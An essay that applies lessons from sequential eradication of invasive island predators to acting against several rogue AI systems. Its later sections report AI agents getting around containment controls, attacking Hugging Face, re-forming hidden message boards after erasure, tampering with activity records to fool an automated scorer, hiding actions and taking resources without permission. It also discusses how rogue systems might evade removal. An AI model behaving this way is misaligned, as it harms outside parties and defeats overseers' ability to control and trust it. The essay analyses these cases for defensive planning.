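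This calculation may be too pessimistic. The population survived decades in which most monitored nests failed, although many of those nests were near houses with many cats. But a lower trigger would have little downside at present, since the losses to rats are far below 20%. Willacy and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin, and say the limit should fall if weeds, hunger or other predators cause more nests to fail.

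Rats could still become a serious problem. On Kure Atoll in the Pacific, where there were many rats and no cats, rats caused 89% to 100% of the tropicbirds' nestling losses each year. Even without increasing in number, Christmas Island's rats might take more eggs if a long dry season reduced their other food or if the adult birds had to fish for longer away from their nests.

### Should managers wait until they can remove everything?

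Leaving the cats alone until a method for rats is ready avoids the risk of release, but the cats keep killing in the meantime. Suppose that method is ten years away. Both invaders will be gone after ten years whether managers remove the cats now or wait, so only the losses during those years differ. Over that time, the native species faces both cats and rats if managers wait, or no cats but perhaps more rats if they act now. Managers can use the break-even rule from Little Barrier to tell which is worse. A longer wait makes the difference larger but doesn't change which choice is better, as long as the yearly losses stay about the same.

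Waiting to remove the cats on Macquarie would have endangered its seabirds. The last cat died in 2000, and managers could not bait the whole island for rabbits and rodents until 2011. At the rate estimated in the early 1970s, cats would have killed more than 600,000 burrowing seabirds in those 11 years. The real number would have been lower because far fewer seabirds were left by then, but with so few left, some species might not have survived the wait. Managers in the 1990s also could not have known how long the wait would be.

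Delay can also lead to extinction, which is irreversible. In the model by Russell and colleagues, eradication had to begin within about 40 years of the cats' arrival to save the seabirds. Waiting another ten years for a way to remove the rats would have been too long. Removing only the cats let the birds recover to a stable population, although this took 500 years. Removing the rats as well would help them further.

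Waiting makes more sense if the second method is nearly ready, or if the released species would be harder to remove later, as a weed would be after filling the soil with seeds. While they wait, managers can protect the most important colonies by trapping predators nearby.

Managers may also delay removal to collect more data, which Raymond and colleagues warn is often impractical or inadvisable. A study is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision, as the discovery of mice on Surprise Island did. If managers would remove the cats whatever they learned about the rats, they can count the rats during the removal.

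### Preparing for a release

Managers should at least begin counting before the first removal. *Investigating the impact of black rats (Rattus rattus)*, a study of Christmas Island's birds, calls baseline data critical for deciding whether to control a predator and for tracking what changes afterwards. Without an earlier count, nobody can tell whether a thousand rats are a surge caused by the removal or the usual number, which is still the problem with the Little Barrier case. The same survey can also record what the invaders eat and any scarce weeds.

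Before starting, managers also need a working method against whichever species they expect to increase. They need to have tested it on the island, have the supplies and permits ready, and have an alternative in case it fails. On Christmas Island, local rat control has reduced rat numbers briefly, so it could protect a few colonies but probably not the whole island.

Managers then need to monitor something that changes early. Adult seabirds can remain numerous for years while hardly any chicks survive, so a count of adults would give a late warning. Rat numbers can rise before the birds suffer, which is why Plein and colleagues prefer them as a trigger, but more rats don't always mean more damage. The share of nests that rats destroy is a direct measure of the harm, though measuring it requires cameras and enough nests. If rats destroyed 40% of all nests, researchers watching 40 nests would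 usually record between 25% and 55%. With that sample, they could easily tell a 40% rate from the 6% recorded in 2018, but not from 30%, so it makes sense to combine several years of results unless the increase is very large.

A useful trigger specifies what to measure, what level requires action and what that action will be. Setting it in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad year. The level depends partly on whether a false alarm or a missed increase would be worse. If rat control is cheap and the native species is close to extinction, it is better to act on a few false alarms than to miss a real increase.

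Managers who remove species one after another also need a rule for when to move on, because stopping too soon lets the first species recover. On Santa Cruz, managers declared the pigs gone once they were more than 95% certain. Baker and Bode instead weigh the cost of another search against the cost of wrongly declaring success. If a search costs $100,000 and a failed eradication would cost $4 million, managers should keep searching until the chance that any animals remain falls below 2.5%. Part of the cost of failure may be hard to estimate, since donors may be less willing to fund the next eradication if the last one failed.

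A trigger is of little use without money to act on it. On Macquarie, money set aside before the cat eradication could have paid for other rabbit control as soon as the virus began to run out.

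## Acting against several rogue AI systems

Managers who plan to remove cats or rats from an island can draw on records of earlier eradications, but anyone who had to act against several rogue AI systems would have none. A rogue AI system runs outside any developer's or operator's control and obtains the resources it needs to keep running. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that AI systems have already broken out of the environments meant to contain them and into other people's computers, but calls full escape hypothetical.

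Nobody has reported several rogue AI systems competing with one another, and there seems to be no published study of whether removing one would release another. Writers have compared AI with invasive species, as in Perrigo's (2026) TIME article *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports a study warning that evolving AI systems could adapt and reproduce faster than any biological species. But release requires at least two invaders, and plans for dealing with rogue AI tend to assume one system or many copies of it. Any claim about release among rogue AI systems is therefore an inference from ecology and ordinary malware.

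### What planners have considered

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) would multiply and acquire resources. METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of these agents, according to the summary in PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. It still gave the threat a lower priority than testing how well agents adapt and act on their own.

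METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) is more reassuring about shutdown. It covers agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down. This is compatible with the 2024 judgement, which concerns agents that have already spread and hidden. Like most invasive species, rogue agents are probably much easier to remove before that happens.

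In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the worst case, a single rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. The paper examines three responses: high-altitude nuclear explosions to damage electronics, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools that would fight the rogue AI. Vermeer considers none of them reliable. The explosions would also cripple human infrastructure, and other countries might mistake them for a nuclear attack. An internet shutdown could slow a rogue AI's spread but would not eradicate it, so in ecological terms it would be a form of control.

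The AI tools come in two kinds. A "hunter/killer" would find the rogue AI and delete it. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Vermeer compares the vermin to an invasive pest introduced on purpose, and warns that AI tools could become "a secondary problem".

If there were several rogue systems, either tool could let one of them surge. A hunter that recognised only one system would leave the others with less competition. Digital vermin would hold back every rogue system they reached, but switching the vermin off would free all the processing power they had been using. Any rogue system that had survived could then expand, as mice did at Tawharanui after managers removed the rats. These are inferences, since Vermeer considers only one rogue AI.

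RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Identifying the attacker proved essential to choosing an international response. If there were several rogue systems, governments would also need to know which one had done what.

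*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) examines how groups of AI agents cause harm. It covers failures to coordinate, conflict and collusion, along with conditions that can contribute to them, such as selection pressures. One of its case studies is collusion between pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market. The paper does not focus on what the rest of a group does after someone removes one member.

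### The message boards at OpenAI

The closest thing to a wild population of AI agents appeared inside OpenAI in 2026. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests under reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

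Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for ways to cheat.

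These agents were not rogue systems as defined above, because they ran on OpenAI's computers as part of OpenAI's tests. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The incident is therefore useful evidence of how agents cooperate, but weak evidence of how rival systems would compete. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to using the word "rogue" for such incidents, because it makes software sound human and obscures other problems.

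OpenAI cut off the agents' communication, but it came back. An earlier group had been leaving messages in a shared store of software packages. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. New tests started the next day, and by the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, counts three such groups in about three months.

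This was regrowth of the same kind of agent, like weeds coming up from buried seed, rather than a release. Patel argues that training had rewarded the model for using the store to communicate, in which case erasing the messages would not have removed the habit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, reports that agents doing harmless web searches had set up even earlier boards elsewhere on the internet, and that these explain a prefix the later agents used in their messages. That would support the idea that the habit persisted in the model itself.

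Accounts differ on what OpenAI was trying to do when it erased the board. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had discovered the messages and took away the agents' ability to post them. Patel says the staff responsible were fixing a security flaw and wiped the board without realising that agents were using it to communicate. The agents got around a deliberate attempt to stop them only if Fortune is right, since on Patel's account nobody had yet tried to stop them.

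### Would removing one system release another?

Removing one rogue system could help another if both were short of the same computing power, money or accounts, and if the removed system's share remained available. The Aisuru botnet gained devices from Rapper Bot because the devices stayed online and vulnerable.

There is some evidence that AI agents take resources without permission. A March opinion piece in Fortune (2026) mentions a Chinese agent diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies the Hugging Face attack as "unauthorized resource acquisition". Neither case involved two AI systems competing for a resource that was too scarce for both.

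The effect of removing one rogue system depends heavily on the kind of resource it frees. Suppose two rogue systems could run on the same 1,000 poorly secured machines. System A occupies 600, system B occupies 300, and 100 are free. If defenders delete A but leave its machines vulnerable, B can spread to all 1,000. If they also secure those 600 machines, B can reach only 400.

Now suppose each system rents 1,000 processors in a market of one million. Removing A would increase the number available to B by about 0.1%, which would hardly affect B's growth. Competitor release is therefore more plausible among systems that run on hacked machines than among systems that pay for computing power.

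Rogue systems could also harm each other through the people trying to stop them. If one attacked conspicuously, companies might fix flaws and cancel stolen passwords that a quieter system was also using. This would resemble the way pigs harmed foxes on Santa Cruz Island by supporting more eagles. Hugging Face's response shut out the agents that were still active, including any that had done little to cause the alarm. If defenders relaxed after removing the conspicuous system, the quiet one could grow. But a conspicuous system might instead protect a quiet one by keeping defenders too busy to notice it.

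Removing one system could also let another surge if the first had been finding and deleting enough of the second's copies to limit their total number. In New Zealand's forests, stoats ate rats, but killing stoats made no measurable difference to rat numbers. Likewise, deleting a rival's copies does little to reduce their number if the rival replaces them within minutes and something else limits the total. Some malware deletes its competitors. The OpenAI agents also had conflicts, but the examples that Wijk and colleagues describe, such as one agent overwriting another's work, arose from poor coordination.

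One system might instead depend on another, using its stolen passwords, its tools or the machines it had hacked. Removing the first could then leave the second unable to operate, as apparently happened to the small services that resold attacks from the booter Webstresser when it was closed. Or the second might start breaking into new computers itself, as the last eagles on Santa Cruz ate more foxes once the pigs had gone. The outcome would depend on whether the second system could replace what the first had provided.

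The OpenAI agents relied on one another a good deal. One found working Hugging Face passwords and shared them with the rest. Another, nearly out of its allotted running time, passed its research to a newer agent with the same task. But they were all trying to cheat on the same test, and it is unknown whether systems with different aims would share resources this way.

Finally, copies of one system might keep each other's numbers down, as adult green crabs did by eating the young. Partial removal could then leave more copies than before. The evidence from OpenAI suggests otherwise, since some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. On 12 July many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, and activity on the board fell sharply. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them. Because so many agents stopped together,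 it is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to losing the coordinators.

Large numbers can still be a disadvantage. In early July the agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. If defenders deleted most of a rogue system's copies, the remainder might attract less attention and last longer. Defenders would then have a reason to keep searching after the obvious activity stops, though copies lasting longer would be very different from the surge of young crabs at Seadrift.

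### How AI systems differ from invasive animals

A rogue AI system might prepare for its removal before defenders act against it. On Santa Cruz, some eagles became wary after seeing trappers catch other eagles. An AI system could learn about defenders' methods by reading.

AI agents have already hidden some of their actions. Fortune (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. In the OpenAI case, at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records contained some falsified actions. When the agents gave a reason, it was to fool an automated scorer. These cases show that agents can conceal their actions, but they are weaker evidence that agents would do so to avoid being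 shut down.

Unlike rats and mice, rival AI systems might also agree to join forces. If one saw defenders remove another, it might offer to cooperate with the rest, and the removal would then produce an alliance instead of a release. Cooperation would be difficult if the systems couldn't trust each other, but the OpenAI agents partly solved that problem within five days. After one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began using digital signatures to prove who they were, though they did not always check the signatures. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some circumstances, so they may have been unusually willing to work together.

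The incident also moved much faster than any ecological release. More than 50 agents were using the new board within a few hours of its first message. After one found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, over 90% of the 533 agents active during that period joined the attack. OpenAI had launched these agents, so the speed shows how quickly they changed what they were doing, not how fast a rogue system could copy itself. Checking for a release once a year, as one might on an island, would still be far too slow.

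Defenders also could not rely on earlier measurements of harm, because an AI system might switch from using computing power to stealing money as soon as conditions changed. Any estimate of how many copies of one system do as much harm as one copy of another would then be out of date. Researchers can estimate how many rats do as much damage as one cat on Christmas Island because the cat will probably hunt much the same prey next year.

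Shared infrastructure gives defenders an option that wildlife managers rarely have. If several rogue systems depended on a model run by one company, that company could cut them all off. This wouldn't work if they ran on freely available models on hacked machines. Defenders might then have to go through cloud providers, payment companies or the owners of vulnerable equipment. Vermeer does not analyse localised measures, such as cutting power to data centres, but thinks they would probably be critical to an overall strategy.

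### What the ecological cases suggest about order

The advice in this section is inference from ecology and malware. Nobody has tested it on rogue AI systems.

The survey of Surprise Island found mice and changed the removal plan, which suggests mapping the interactions among rogue systems before removing any of them. Defenders would want to know which systems share machines, passwords or an underlying model, and whether any delete or depend on others. They would also need to look beyond the systems that had attracted attention. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI left the earlier boards out of what the outside investigators could examine.

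Such a map would take time. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to study roughly 1,300 records of agents' activity. OpenAI helped them, and the agents had run on the company's own computers. Rogue systems scattered across many countries would be much harder to study.

The British advertising that deterred booters' customers suggests choosing measures that reduce a resource all the rogue systems need. In the example with 1,000 machines, securing and cleaning any 600 would leave at most 400 for A and B together. Defenders could do this without knowing which system was on which machine, so it would also help when they couldn't identify an attacker.

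Relying on one measure against several rogue systems has its own danger, as the loss of Macquarie's rabbit virus showed. If the systems all found a way around that measure, it would fail against all of them at once. This suggests that defenders should have a second measure that doesn't depend on the first.

The experience on Macquarie also suggests preparing to act against the second system before acting against the first. Full funding to remove the island's rabbits came years after the last cat died. With AI systems, a week's delay could be too long. Preparation would include securing legal authority, reaching agreements between companies and governments, and deciding how much growth in the second system would trigger action. Vermeer similarly concludes that a government that plans with partners before a crisis could have more possible responses than one acting alone at short notice.

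Mice went unnoticed in Tawharanui's forest before the removals and were abundant afterwards, which is a reason to watch minor rogue systems. Suppose a small rogue system runs on 10 of 1,000 machines and a large one runs on the rest. If defenders delete the large one without securing its machines, and the small one doubles every two days, it could spread to all 1,000 in about two weeks. A small system's potential to grow is therefore a better guide to the risk than its current size. Its current activity can also mislead, as with the boards set up during harmless web searches.

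The last inference is that defenders should not leave one rogue system running to restrain another. On Little Barrier, the cats that probably kept rat numbers down also killed petrels. A rogue system that suppressed another would likewise do harm itself, and the two might start cooperating.

Using a new AI system as the restraint raises similar problems. Vermeer doubts that a hunter/killer AI could be independent enough to defeat a rogue AI while remaining under human control, though it might have much more computing power. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that the OpenAI incident tested the idea of countering rogue AI with other AI and that the idea proved inadequate. That seems too strong a conclusion from one incident, but the investigation did show a difficulty with relying on AI. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies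 of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found no case of the model lying but could not rule it out.

### The danger of waiting

Every rogue system can grow during mapping and preparation. Suppose systems A and B each have 100 copies and double every five days. Defenders will not be ready to act against B for ten days, so they can either remove A now or wait and remove both together.

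| Choice | Copies on day ten, just before the final action | Copy-days over the ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then remove both | 800 | About 4,300 |
| Remove A now; B then doubles every four days | About 570 | About 2,700 |

A copy-day is one copy running for one day, a rough measure of harm if all copies are equally harmful. Removing A immediately is better here, even though it releases B. More copies would be running on day ten than if A had been left alone only if the release cut B's doubling time to less than about 3.3 days.

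The comparison changes if B learns from A's removal. Suppose the action against B on day ten fails because B has prepared for it, but would otherwise have worked. Acting early avoided about 1,600 copy-days, but B's 570 copies would add that many in less than three days. Whether to act in stages may therefore depend less on how fast the second system grows than on whether it learns from the first action how to survive. Using a different method against each system would reduce that risk.

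The systems may also differ in how much harm each copy does, as ransomware groups differ in how much they extort. Defenders might accept a large increase in B if A were much more dangerous. They would need good evidence of that difference, because a system that has done little harm so far may have lacked the means to do more.

OpenAI's experience shows how easy it is not to act on a warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using a message board. They decided the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later from a new round of tests, so stopping the earlier test might not have prevented it unless OpenAI had also changed the conditions that let agents communicate.

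Preparing before any system escapes would make the choice easier. If defenders in the example needed two days instead of ten to get ready, A and B would have only about 260 copies between them when they removed both. There would then be little reason to remove A first and risk warning B.
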